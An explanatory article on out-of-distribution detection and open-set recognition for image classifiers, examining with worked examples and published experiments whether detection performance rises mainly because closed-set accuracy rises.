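# Does out-of-distribution detection improve only because classifiers become more accurate?

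## Testing a classifier on classes it was never taught

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs to a machine-learning model that come from a different distribution than its training data. Researchers study it most often with image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list of known classes. Suppose the known classes are "cat", "dog" and "horse". The share of new cat, dog and horse photographs that the classifier labels correctly is its closed-set accuracy, or in-distribution accuracy. To test OOD detection, a developer can also feed in photographs of teapots and measure how well the network's outputs separate them from the animals.

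Classifiers in use do encounter classes they were never taught. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the examples of a food classifier that receives selfies and a self-driving system that should hand control back to the driver when it encounters a kind of object absent from its training images. Researchers developed many special methods for detecting such inputs. Then Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, reported that detection performance closely tracks closed-set accuracy, which raised the question of how much the special methods had contributed.

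### Logits, probabilities and the missing label

The earlier layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer combines the features into one raw score per known class. These raw scores are the logits, and the softmax formula converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces logits of 2 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 1 for "horse". The exponentials are about 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 4.7%, 93.6% and 1.7%, so the classifier labels the photograph "dog".

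Given an image of a teapot, a classifier trained on three other classes still assigns it to one of those three. The classifier has no teapot logit, its three probabilities must sum to one, and the class with the largest probability becomes the label. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows rocks that were labeled "baseball" and a fish from outside the known classes that was labeled "hammerhead".

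Even for an unknown object, the three probabilities are often far from a third each, because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top probability averaged 91%. Adding an "other" class helps only with the kinds of unknown objects that the developer thought to collect, and as Bendale and Boult point out, nobody can train on every possible unknown.

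### Turning the outputs into a detector

A detector needs a score for each image and a threshold below which the image counts as unknown. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the 93.6% in the dog example. They used it to compare images, because unknown images tend to get lower values than known ones, even if all the values are too high. The noise experiment shows why they did not offer MSP as a trustworthy measure of confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls MSP a baseline that is still "nontrivial to surpass".

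The maximum logit score (MLS) is the largest logit before softmax. Suppose the teapot's logits are −1, 2 and −2, each 3 lower than the dog's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the teapot also gets a 93.6% probability of being a dog, and MSP is the same for both images. But MLS is 5 for the dog and 2 for the teapot. Vaze and colleagues also point out that softmax removes much of the information in the overall size of the features, which tends to be smaller for unfamiliar images.

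Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues had already proposed the same score, called MaxLogit, in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) to address a different problem. When a classifier has hundreds of classes, many of them look alike. If it is trained on two similar breeds of terrier, an ordinary terrier may get a logit of 9 for each breed and 1 for everything else. Its MLS is still 9, but its MSP is about 50%, low enough that a detector may reject a familiar dog just because its exact breed is unclear.

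MSP and MLS are post-hoc detectors, which means they are scoring rules applied to an already trained classifier. Other methods change the training. In outlier exposure, for instance, developers train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on an extra set of example outliers, hoping that it will do the same on other kinds of unknowns.

### An AUROC by hand

A stricter threshold rejects more teapots but also more dogs. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher "known" score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

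In an invented example, three known images score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three unknown images score 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. Each known image can be paired with each unknown one, which gives nine pairs.

| | Unknown, 0.85 | Unknown, 0.50 | Unknown, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 0.95 | known higher | known higher | known higher |
| Known, 0.80 | **unknown higher** | known higher | known higher |
| Known, 0.60 | **unknown higher** | known higher | known higher |

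The known image wins seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 77.8%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

Measuring the area under the curve gives the same answer. The threshold starts so high that the detector accepts nothing, then drops past one score at a time. The detector first accepts a known image (0.95), then an unknown one (0.85), then the two remaining known images, and finally the two remaining unknowns. Plotting the accepted share of known images against the accepted share of unknown images gives a staircase. Its height is 1/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 7/9.

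AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would leave it at 77.8%. It doesn't depend on whether the classifier labelled the known images correctly. The image that scored 0.60 could be a horse that the classifier labelled "cat", and it would still count as known. Closed-set accuracy and AUROC are therefore separate measurements, and their definitions don't require them to rise or fall together.

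Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is less suitable when one group far outnumbers the other. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are unknown, and a detector catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the 990 known ones. Then 99 of its 108 flags are false alarms, even though its AUROC could still be respectable.

### What counts as unknown

Several research communities work on versions of this problem. One version, open-set recognition, means classifying images of known classes while flagging images of classes absent from training. Walter Scheirer and three colleagues formalised it in 2013, and their abstract contrasts it with the "closed set" testing that almost all earlier evaluations had used. In Vaze and colleagues' formulation, the training labels come from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of known classes, and test images may come from $\mathcal{C}$ or from a set $\mathcal{U}$ of unseen classes.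 For each image $x$, the model returns a probability for every class in $\mathcal{C}$, assuming the image belongs to one of them, and a separate score $\mathcal{S}(y \in \mathcal{C} \mid x)$ for whether it does.

OOD detection is in principle broader than open-set recognition, because a new input can differ from the training data in any way. In image classification the two tasks nearly coincide, and Yang and colleagues treat them as the same problem, tested under different conventions. Open-set researchers split one dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back four. OOD researchers train on one whole dataset and use other datasets as the unknowns. Open-set conventions also discourage extra training data, so they rule out outlier exposure, which depends on it.

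Anomaly detection differs more. It treats all normal items as a single group and doesn't need to identify their classes. An item may be anomalous because it is the wrong kind of thing, or because it is the right kind but has a defect, such as a scratch on a part in factory inspection.

That last contrast is an example of the difference between semantic shift and covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class. In a covariate shift, the label stays the same but the image looks different because of blur, lighting or artistic style. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, a covariate shift changes only the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while a semantic shift changes both $P(X)$ and the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, instead define semantic shift with $P(X)$ held fixed.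 Their definition is tidier but hard to reconcile with photographs, since adding a new animal also adds new images and so changes $P(X)$.

Real test sets tend to change both the classes and the general look of the images. Wang and colleagues cite the common practice of testing a classifier trained on ImageNet (about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly of objects) on pictures from Places, a collection of scenes, as the unknowns. Because both things change, a high AUROC isn't enough to tell which change the detector picked up. The difference also matters in practice. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the right response may be to denoise an input, throw it away or retrain the model, depending on the shift.

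Researchers also grade unknown images by difficulty, from near-OOD images, which closely resemble the known classes, to far-OOD images, which barely resemble them. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten everyday classes), the 100 other object classes of CIFAR-100 are near and pictures of house numbers are far. Sources draw the boundary differently. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, reserved "near" for purely semantic shift and "far" for cases that also had an obvious covariate shift. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), sorts the CIFAR test sets by content but the ImageNet ones by how well existing detectors perform on them. On ImageNet, "near" therefore partly means "hard", so detectors do worse on near-OOD images there by construction. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image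 Classification* (Genç, 2026) describes the current grouping more loosely, as based on semantic or visual similarity. Unknown images can also be closer to the known classes than in any of these examples. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) mentions classifiers of facial expressions, where the unknown image can be the same face with a different expression.

### Spotting a shift and coping with one

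OOD generalisation means classifying shifted inputs of known classes correctly. For example, Zhang and colleagues hold that a good classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a dog "dog". OOD detection, in its usual semantic form, means rejecting inputs from classes the classifier was never taught, such as a teapot when it has no teapot class. Their similar names make the two literatures easy to confuse, and the two goals can conflict, because a detector that reacts to blur will reject dogs that the classifier could have labelled correctly. Sometimes the user wants such inputs rejected. Yang and colleagues mention medical images, where it may be safer to reject anything that departs from the training data, even if the diagnosis would have been right.

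*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) studies generalisation, and uses "out-of-distribution performance" to mean accuracy. For each pair of datasets, Miller and colleagues trained many models on the first, tested them on held-out images from it and on images from the second with a compatible set of labels, and plotted one accuracy against the other. No model had to flag anything, so the study cannot settle whether accurate classifiers are better at detecting images from classes they were never taught, even if its scatter plots resemble those from detection studies.

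### The old expectation, and three claims

Plots of this kind come with a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman's coefficient applies the same measure to ranks instead of values, so it equals 1 if the model with the higher accuracy always has the higher AUROC, even if the points lie along a curve.

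Before 2021 it was reasonable to expect a weak or negative correlation between accuracy on known classes and detection of new ones. Vaze and colleagues describe the worry as overfitting. A stronger classifier may have fitted its features so tightly to the known classes that it does badly on anything else. For example, a network can get better at telling cats, dogs and horses apart by keeping only the features that distinguish those three and discarding those that would have shown a teapot to be different. Terrance Boult and colleagues also doubted in principle that low confidence is a sign of novelty, writing in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) that "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier can be unsure about a dim photograph of a dog, which is a class it knows, yet give 93.6% confidence to the teapot, which it was never taught.

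Reporting habits made the expectation hard to check. According to Vaze and colleagues, papers on new methods usually treated closed-set accuracy as something to preserve, and often didn't report it. Suppose a new method reaches an AUROC of 85% where the baseline had 80%. If its developers also trained for longer and with better data augmentation, the extra five points might come from the method or from a more accurate classifier. Readers can't tell which without the closed-set accuracy of both the baseline and the new method.

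Discussions of the correlation tend to slide between three claims:

- (a) Across ordinary models, closed-set accuracy predicts detection.
- (b) Raising a classifier's accuracy causes its detection to rise.
- (c) No method improves detection at fixed accuracy.

Claims (a) and (b) need different kinds of evidence. For (a), it is enough to plot accuracy against AUROC for many classifiers, though the answer may depend on which classifiers and unknown classes are included. Claim (b) needs experiments that change accuracy and measure AUROC. These are hard to interpret because longer training or a larger network changes the features and logits as well as the accuracy. Better features could be raising both accuracy and AUROC, in which case the higher accuracy would not be what improves detection.

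Claim (c) is a universal negative, so a single sound counterexample refutes it. Suppose the accuracies and AUROCs of ten classifiers fall on a rising line, and an eleventh, trained by a new method, has average accuracy but an AUROC five points above the line. The correlation barely changes, so (a) still holds and (b) may well hold too, but (c) is false. The five points are differential progress, a gain on a safety measure beyond what the accompanying gain in general capability would predict. Miller and colleagues made the same distinction for generalisation, declining to conclude that raising in-distribution accuracy was the only way, or even the best way, to improve accuracy on shifted data.

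Taken literally, (c) is a very strong claim. Switching from MSP to MLS changes no labels, because the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, so any gain in AUROC comes with no change in accuracy. The weaker version worth arguing about is that such gains are small, or that they vanish when the classifier or the test set changes.

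## The Oxford experiments: accuracy on known classes against detection of unknown ones

Vaze and three colleagues in Oxford's Visual Geometry Group provided the first solid support for claim (a), that closed-set accuracy predicts detection across ordinary models. Their paper, *A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?*, appeared as a preprint in October 2021 and at the ICLR conference in 2022. They ran one experiment with a small network on standard open-set benchmarks and another with ImageNet classifiers that other people had trained.

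### A small network on the standard benchmarks

The small network, VGG32, is a lightweight variant of the VGG architecture. Its nine convolutional layers reduce an image to 128 features. Vaze and colleagues trained it in three ways.

The baseline was ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss, using MSP as the detection score. For each training image, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label.

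The second method was ARPL (adversarial reciprocal point learning), by Guangyao Chen and colleagues. For each known class, the network learns a "reciprocal point", a location in feature space that represents everything outside that class. The further an image's features lie from the reciprocal point for "dog", the higher the probability of "dog". If the known classes are cat, dog and horse, a teapot's features should lie fairly close to all three reciprocal points, because a teapot belongs to none of those classes. The detection score is the largest distance between the image's features and any reciprocal point, measured as Euclidean distance plus cosine distance. Images with low scores are classed as "unknown".

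ARPL+CS adds "confusing samples", artificial points that adversarial training generates as stand-ins for unseen classes. The training pushes them to be equally far from every reciprocal point, so that they resemble no known class more than another.

The benchmarks all reuse existing image datasets, with some classes held back from training:

| Benchmark | Images | Known classes | Unknown classes |
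|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 6 | the other 4 |
| SVHN | photographed house numbers | 6 | the other 4 |
| CIFAR10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles | 6 | the other 4 |
| CIFAR+10 | as above, plus CIFAR-100 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 10 from CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR+50 | as above, plus CIFAR-100 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 classes from ImageNet | 20 | the other 180 |

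Results depend on which classes are known, so researchers conventionally repeat each benchmark with five different splits and average the results. Vaze and colleagues did the same, but they had doubts about the benchmarks. In CIFAR+10, for example, the known classes might be airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and the unknown ones might include bee, porcupine and baby. A network could separate these groups by colour or texture without learning what makes a new class.

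They then plotted accuracy against AUROC for three methods on five benchmarks, which gave 15 averaged points. The plot also shows the individual splits, but it leaves out CIFAR+10, whose points nearly coincided with those of CIFAR+50. The Pearson correlation was 0.95.

AUROC ignores whether the known images get the right labels, which is an advantage when testing for a correlation with accuracy, as this plot does. The usual combined measure, the open-set classification rate (OSCR), credits a known image only if the classifier both accepts it and labels it correctly. OSCR would therefore tend to rise with accuracy even if detection stayed the same. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques (2024)* strongly discourages using AUROC for open-set recognition because it doesn't measure whether known images are labelled correctly, which is a reasonable objection if the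 aim is to choose a system to deploy.

### How much of the 0.95 comes from the datasets

The 15 points differ in dataset as well as in method. On MNIST, networks classify the known digits almost perfectly and also separate the unseen digits well, while both tasks are harder on TinyImageNet. A line through the pooled points would therefore slope upwards even if, within each dataset, the more accurate methods were no better at detection.

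An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose three methods reach accuracies of 97%, 98% and 99% on an easy dataset, with AUROCs of 99%, 98% and 97%. On a hard dataset they reach accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79%, with AUROCs of 79%, 78% and 77%. Within each dataset the correlation is −1, because the more accurate method is always the worse detector. Pooling all six points gives a correlation of 0.99.

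So the 0.95 correlation by itself shows only that networks tend to detect unknown classes well on the tasks where they classify known classes well. This is less surprising than better classifiers being better detectors, which would need other evidence.

The individual splits don't settle the matter either. According to the paper's appendix, the standard deviation between TinyImageNet splits was 4.4 to 5.4 points for accuracy, depending on the method, but only 1.4 to 1.6 points for AUROC. The slope of a fitted line can't exceed the ratio of the two, so within TinyImageNet AUROC rose by at most about a third of a point for each point of accuracy, compared with about 0.8 for a line running corner to corner across the pooled plot. But the splits differ in which 20 classes the network had to tell apart, and some sets are easier to confuse than others, so the extra accuracy on an easy split is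 little evidence of a better network.

The appendix to Vaze and colleagues' paper has a better test, which keeps the dataset fixed and varies the training. It lists nine results for VGG32 on TinyImageNet, collected while they were building an improved baseline. Accuracy ranges from 64.3% to 85.3% and AUROC from 68.9% to 84.0%, and they report a correlation of 0.93. Two of the nine results come from the same weak network, scored once with MSP and once with MLS. Without those two, the correlation is about 0.94, so it doesn't depend on that network.

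When the researchers deliberately improved the classifier, AUROC rose too. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the relationship depends on the classifier and not just on the dataset. It is also the closest that either correlation experiment comes to testing claim (b), that raising accuracy causes detection to improve. But better features could have caused both gains.

A second test in the appendix uses four ResNets, a widely used type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unknowns. The correlation was 0.97, but it is based on only four points. If the networks were a random sample, a conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to nearly 1.

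Comparisons between training methods on a fixed dataset are less consistent. Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 study shares two authors with the Oxford paper, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used six other datasets as unknowns. Ordinary training gave 95.5% accuracy and an average AUROC of 94.4% with MLS. ARPL+CS gave 91.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 95.1%, so the less accurate network detected unknowns slightly better. On TinyImageNet, ARPL+CS did better on both measures.

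The link between accuracy and AUROC may also weaken at very high accuracies. When Vaze and colleagues added a fourth method to their plot (OSRCI, which trains on generated images that resemble the known classes but belong to none of them), they still found the overall trend, but it looked less clear at that end. They suggest that either AUROC is also close to 100% there, which leaves little room for a pattern to show, or the link does weaken as accuracy nears its maximum. We can't tell which is right from the MNIST results, because nearly every method scores close to 100% on both accuracy and AUROC.

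### Two thousand unknown classes for ImageNet

The second experiment avoids the pooling problem by testing every network on the same known and unknown classes. The networks, downloaded from a public library, classify images into the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They came from three convolutional families (VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet) and two newer designs, the vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer.

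The unknown classes came from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned-up version of the full ImageNet database with about 11,000 categories, including the standard 1,000. Drawing the unknown classes from the same database was meant to separate semantic shift from other differences. *The Semantic Shift Benchmark* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper on these test sets, criticizes most benchmarks for leaving it unclear which kind of difference they test.

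Vaze and colleagues graded the unknown classes by difficulty using WordNet, the database from which ImageNet takes its categories. WordNet arranges concepts in a hierarchy from general to specific. For example, an elephant is a placental, which is a mammal, which is a vertebrate, which is an animal. The distance between two classes is the number of steps along the tree from one to the other. In a simplified tree where "zebra" also sits directly under "placental", an elephant is two steps from a zebra, one up and one down. If "reptile" sits under "vertebrate" and "snake" under "reptile", an elephant is five steps from a snake.

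They ranked the candidate classes by the sum of their distances to all 1,000 known classes. They then picked 1,000 "Easy" classes, which are far from the known ones, and 1,000 "Hard" classes, which are close. Each set has 50,000 test images, as many as the known classes have.

Because the distances are summed, "Hard" means close to the known classes on the whole. It doesn't necessarily mean that an unknown class has a near-twin among them. Suppose one unknown class is 2 steps from a single known class and 20 steps from the other 999, for a total of 19,982. Another is 15 steps from all of them, for a total of 15,000. The second counts as harder, although a classifier might well confuse the first with its one close relative. (For their fine-grained tests on birds, cars and aircraft, the same researchers graded each unknown class by its most similar known class instead.)

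The grading picked out harder classes on average. A ResNet-50 scored with MLS had an AUROC of 78.7% on the Easy set and 72.8% on the Hard set. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Open-set researchers had traditionally measured difficulty by "openness", which depends only on the relative numbers of known and unknown classes. Given these results, the kind of unknown class seems to matter much more than that measure implied.

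Across all the architectures, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the Hard set and 0.63 on the Easy set. Squared, these correlations mean that a linear relationship with accuracy accounts for about 77% of the variation in AUROC on the Hard set and 40% on the Easy set. So on the Easy set, most of the differences in detection between networks were either unrelated to accuracy or not linearly related to it.

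Vaze and colleagues attributed the weaker correlations to the large differences between architectures, and found no family that was remarkably better than the others at detection. The vision transformer departed from the trend on both sets, but its pretraining data included some of the "unknown" classes, so its result is hard to compare with the rest.

Within the ResNet family, the correlations rose to 1.00 on the Easy set and 0.99 on the Hard set. Each figure comes from five networks of the same design but different sizes, ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101 and 152, named for their number of layers. Any two quantities that improve steadily as a network gets deeper will correlate strongly across these five. Even five networks would be informative if they were a random sample, since a 95% interval around 0.99 would run from about 0.85 to nearly 1. Accuracy is a very good predictor of detection within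 this family, but the correlations don't show whether accuracy or depth is responsible.

In contrast to the Oxford large-scale result, Wang and colleagues report an "inverse correlation" between accuracy and detection on large datasets, though they write that the two are positively related on small ones. They give no coefficient with this claim, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on it. It may not directly contradict the Oxford plots, because their main large-scale comparison keeps the architecture fixed at ResNet-50 and changes the training method, while the Oxford one compares different architectures. A correlation can be positive in one set of models and negative in another without either measurement being wrong.

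### From calibration to detection

Vaze and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect the correlation. It starts from calibration, which is about whether a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the images that a perfectly calibrated classifier labels with 80% confidence, it gets 80% right. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label and $y$ the true one, then

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

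The argument runs as follows:

1. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the classifier reports the true probabilities.
2. With unlimited training data, a classifier at the minimum of such a loss is perfectly calibrated.
3. A classifier that makes fewer errors on test images is probably closer to this minimum, and is therefore better calibrated.
4. If low confidence is a sign of an unknown class, then a more accurate classifier should be a better detector.

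The claim about cross-entropy is mathematically correct. Suppose that 70% of images that look a certain way are dogs and the other 30% are cats. A classifier that assigns a 70% probability to "dog" has an average loss of 0.61 on them. Overconfidence, such as assigning 90%, raises the loss to 0.76, and underconfidence, such as assigning 50%, raises it to 0.69.

Vaze and colleagues acknowledge that the link from test error to calibration is an assumption. Accuracy depends only on which label the classifier ranks first. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always assigns 99% confidence is more accurate but worse calibrated than one that is right 80% of the time and always assigns 80%. Networks trained on finite data can behave like either one.

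Even a well-calibrated classifier may be poor at detecting unknown classes, because calibration is defined only on images of the known ones. For example, two classifiers could give identical outputs for every cat, dog and horse, with confidences between 50% and 98%, while one gives every teapot a confidence of 40% and the other gives it 99%. They would have the same accuracy and calibration, but at telling teapots from animals the first would have an AUROC of 100% and the second an AUROC of 0%.

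The step would still fail if the definition of calibration were extended to unknown images. Every label the classifier could give a teapot is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be zero. But the classifier's three probabilities sum to one, so the highest must be at least a third.

Calibration also differs from AUROC because it depends on the values of the scores. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on known classes and reports 90% confidence for every image, known or unknown, is perfectly calibrated on the known classes. But its AUROC for detecting unknown images is 50%, because every known image ties with every unknown one.

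The argument holds only if trained networks do in fact respond to unfamiliar images much as they respond to difficult familiar ones. In an appendix, Vaze and colleagues describe a mechanism that would produce this. They trained VGG32 on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average size of its feature vectors. The sizes were similar for known and unknown images at the start, but grew much more for known images as training went on.

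Their explanation is based on the loss. In a network without constant offsets in its last layer, doubling the features doubles every logit. The earlier dog photograph had logits of 2 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 1 for "horse". Its loss is 0.066, and doubling the logits cuts that to 0.003. If the photograph were really of a cat, the loss would be 3.07, and doubling the logits would raise it to 6.00. Training therefore favours large features where the network is right and small ones where it is likely to be wrong. Vaze and colleagues suggest that a stronger classifier produces larger features for the known classes but smaller ones for images it is uncertain about, which will tend to include images of new classes. Wang and colleagues later found the same difference in feature size with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds.

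This makes the last step more plausible for unknown images that resemble the known classes than for images that resemble nothing in the training data. In another appendix, Vaze and colleagues tested two CIFAR-100 classifiers with MLS. The first had an AUROC of 77.7% with CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknowns and 73.5% with random noise. The second, a stronger pretrained model, had 83.2% and 78.9%. The stronger classifier was better at both, which fits the correlation, but both classifiers were worse at rejecting noise than photographs of new objects. Vaze and colleagues call the finding "peculiar" and take it as evidence that detecting new classes and detecting other kinds of shift may need different solutions.

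## Better-trained baselines against specialised methods

If detection improves with accuracy, a more accurate ordinary classifier should also be a better detector. Vaze and colleagues tested this by training a plain cross-entropy network with standard techniques for raising accuracy, then comparing it with methods designed for open-set recognition.

### From 57.7% to 83.0% on TinyImageNet

Papers on new methods usually quoted an AUROC of 57.7% for the plain classifier on TinyImageNet, which isn't much better than guessing. That number came from a 2018 paper by Lawrence Neal and colleagues, which introduced OSRCI and the standard benchmarks. Vaze and colleagues found from the public code that Neal's team had trained every model for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training images. When Vaze's team trained the same small network for 100 epochs, using the settings from the ARPL paper, MSP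 already reached 68.9%.

They then changed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights, so that it fell along a smooth cosine curve instead of dropping in steps. In the longest runs it jumped back to the top of the curve twice, and it climbed from zero over the first 20 epochs (a "warm-up"). They also replaced random cropping with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions to the training images. The last change to the training of a single network was label smoothing, in which the target for a dog photograph might be 90% "dog" and 5% each for "cat" and "horse", instead of 100% "dog".

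| Training | Score | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, stepped learning rate, random crops | MSP | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Same network | MLS | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, cosine learning rate | MLS | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Cutout (masks part of each image) | MLS | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| RandAugment instead of Cutout | MLS | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs, two restarts | MLS | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Warm-up added | MLS | 82.5 | 78.4 |
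| Label smoothing added | MLS | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Ensemble of five networks | MLS | 85.3 | 84.0 |

The researchers chose the strength of the augmentation and label smoothing by measuring accuracy on held-out images of known classes. They didn't tune these settings on unknown images, so detection improved as a by-product of tuning for accuracy.

But not every step fits the idea that accuracy drives detection. Between the second and seventh rows, accuracy rises by 18.2 points and AUROC by 8.8, or about half a point of AUROC per point of accuracy. At that rate, the 1.7 points of accuracy that label smoothing then adds would raise AUROC by about 0.8 points. AUROC rises by 4.6. Most of this gain therefore probably came from something other than accuracy, perhaps the effect of label smoothing on the size of the logits. It is hard to say how general this is, because TinyImageNet was the only one of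 the six benchmarks on which label smoothing improved validation accuracy.

### Dividing up a gain of 15.6 points

Vaze and colleagues applied the improved training to all six standard benchmarks, leaving out the ensemble to keep the comparison with earlier methods fair. The averages below come from their results on each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR10 | TinyImageNet | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
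| Plain, MSP, published | 67.7 | 57.7 | 79.0 |
| Plain, MSP, retrained | 90.1 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| Plain, MLS, retrained | 93.6 | 83.0 | 94.6 |
| OSRCI, published | 69.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| OSRCI, retrained | 87.2 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| ARPL+CS, published | 91.0 | 78.2 | 93.0 |
| ARPL+CS, retrained | 93.9 | 82.5 | 94.5 |
| OpenHybrid, published | 95.0 | 79.3 | 93.4 |

The plain classifier gained 15.6 points on average. Retraining it while keeping MSP as the score added 13.9 points, nearly nine tenths of the gain, and switching to the logit-based MLS added the other 1.7. The switch added 3.5 points on CIFAR10 but only 0.3 on TinyImageNet.

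With MLS, the retrained classifier also scored 0.7 points higher on average than the best earlier result on each dataset, whichever method achieved it. Its lead over any single method is larger, at 1.2 points over OpenHybrid and 1.6 over ARPL+CS. OpenHybrid, by Hongjie Zhang and colleagues, trains a second model alongside the classifier to estimate how probable an image's features are under the training data, and treats improbable images as unknown. OpenHybrid still scored higher on CIFAR10, with 95.0% against the retrained classifier's 93.6%.

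The 0.7-point figure also excludes some results from larger networks. In their appendix, Vaze and colleagues list a published score of 96.8% on CIFAR+50 for a larger network trained with RPL, the predecessor of ARPL, compared with 96.5% for the retrained small network.

### Why the logits help

MSP can be rewritten in terms of the gaps between the largest logit, $z_{\max}$, and each of the logits:

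$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-(z_{\max}-z_j)}}$$

Suppose a dog that looks a little like a cat has logits of 8 for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 1 for "horse". Its MSP is 88.1%, because the "cat" logit is only 2 below the "dog" logit. A teapot with logits of 0, 3 and 0 has a higher MSP of 90.9%, because its "dog" logit is 3 above the others. MSP therefore ranks the teapot as more familiar than the dog. MLS ranks them correctly, with scores of 10 for the dog and 3 for the teapot.

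MLS benefits from known images having larger features, which tend to produce larger logits. Softmax keeps some of this information, since doubling every logit also doubles the gaps between them, but combines it with how close the classes' logits are to each other. Vaze and colleagues found that even the length of the feature vector, without reference to any class, worked very well as a detection score on CIFAR10.

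A larger ImageNet test in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* supports this. Halil Bisgin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on dog breeds and used objects such as vehicles and food as the unknowns. Switching from MSP to MLS raised AUROC from 88.1% to 96.9%. In a harder test with other four-legged animals as the unknowns, AUROC rose from 77.3% to 85.2%. Both gains are much larger than the 1.7-point average in the Oxford experiments. Because accuracy stayed the same, they also refute the literal version of claim (c), that no method improves detection at fixed accuracy.

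MLS isn't better than MSP on every measure. On the weakest TinyImageNet network, it raised AUROC by 0.7 points but lowered OSCR, which also requires correct labels, from 51.4% to 50.7%. One likely reason is that MSP gives low scores to known images when the classifier splits its probability between two classes. The classifier often mislabels those images, so accepting them doesn't raise OSCR.

### Giving the specialised methods the same training

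A well-trained plain classifier had so far beaten specialised methods that used older training. This comparison was unfair to the specialised methods, just as earlier ones had been unfair to the plain classifier, so Vaze and colleagues also retrained OSRCI and ARPL+CS with longer schedules and stronger augmentation.

Retraining improved ARPL+CS by 1.6 points on average, which left it 0.03 points behind the retrained plain classifier with MLS. In the published figures, it had been 14.0 points ahead of the plain classifier with MSP. The near-tie depends on using MLS, because retrained ARPL+CS was still 1.7 points better than the retrained classifier with MSP. But MLS requires no extra training, so it is reasonable to include it in the baseline.

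OSRCI improved by 5.8 points after retraining but lost its lead. Its published average was 1.8 points above the plain baseline, but its retrained average was 6.2 points below the plain classifier, even when that classifier used MSP. This may understate what OSRCI can do, because the researchers improved the training of its classifier but not of its image generator.

They also tried to retrain OpenHybrid, but their version did much worse than the published one. They attribute this to the original's training, which ran for 10,000 epochs with far larger batches. So we don't know whether the plain classifier would match OpenHybrid if both were trained with the same amount of computation.

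These results are strong evidence that earlier papers used a weak baseline, and that much of the apparent progress over it could have come from ordinary training. They are less informative about whether accuracy itself improves detection, because the training changes could also have affected detection directly.

Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, can raise accuracy while making out-of-distribution detection worse. When Wang and colleagues added it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, but average AUROC with MLS fell from 94.4% to 86.6% across six outside datasets. On the standard open-set splits, however, AUROC rose by 0.3 points. Researchers who later trained one network in 56 ways found more evidence that such training recipes can hurt detection.

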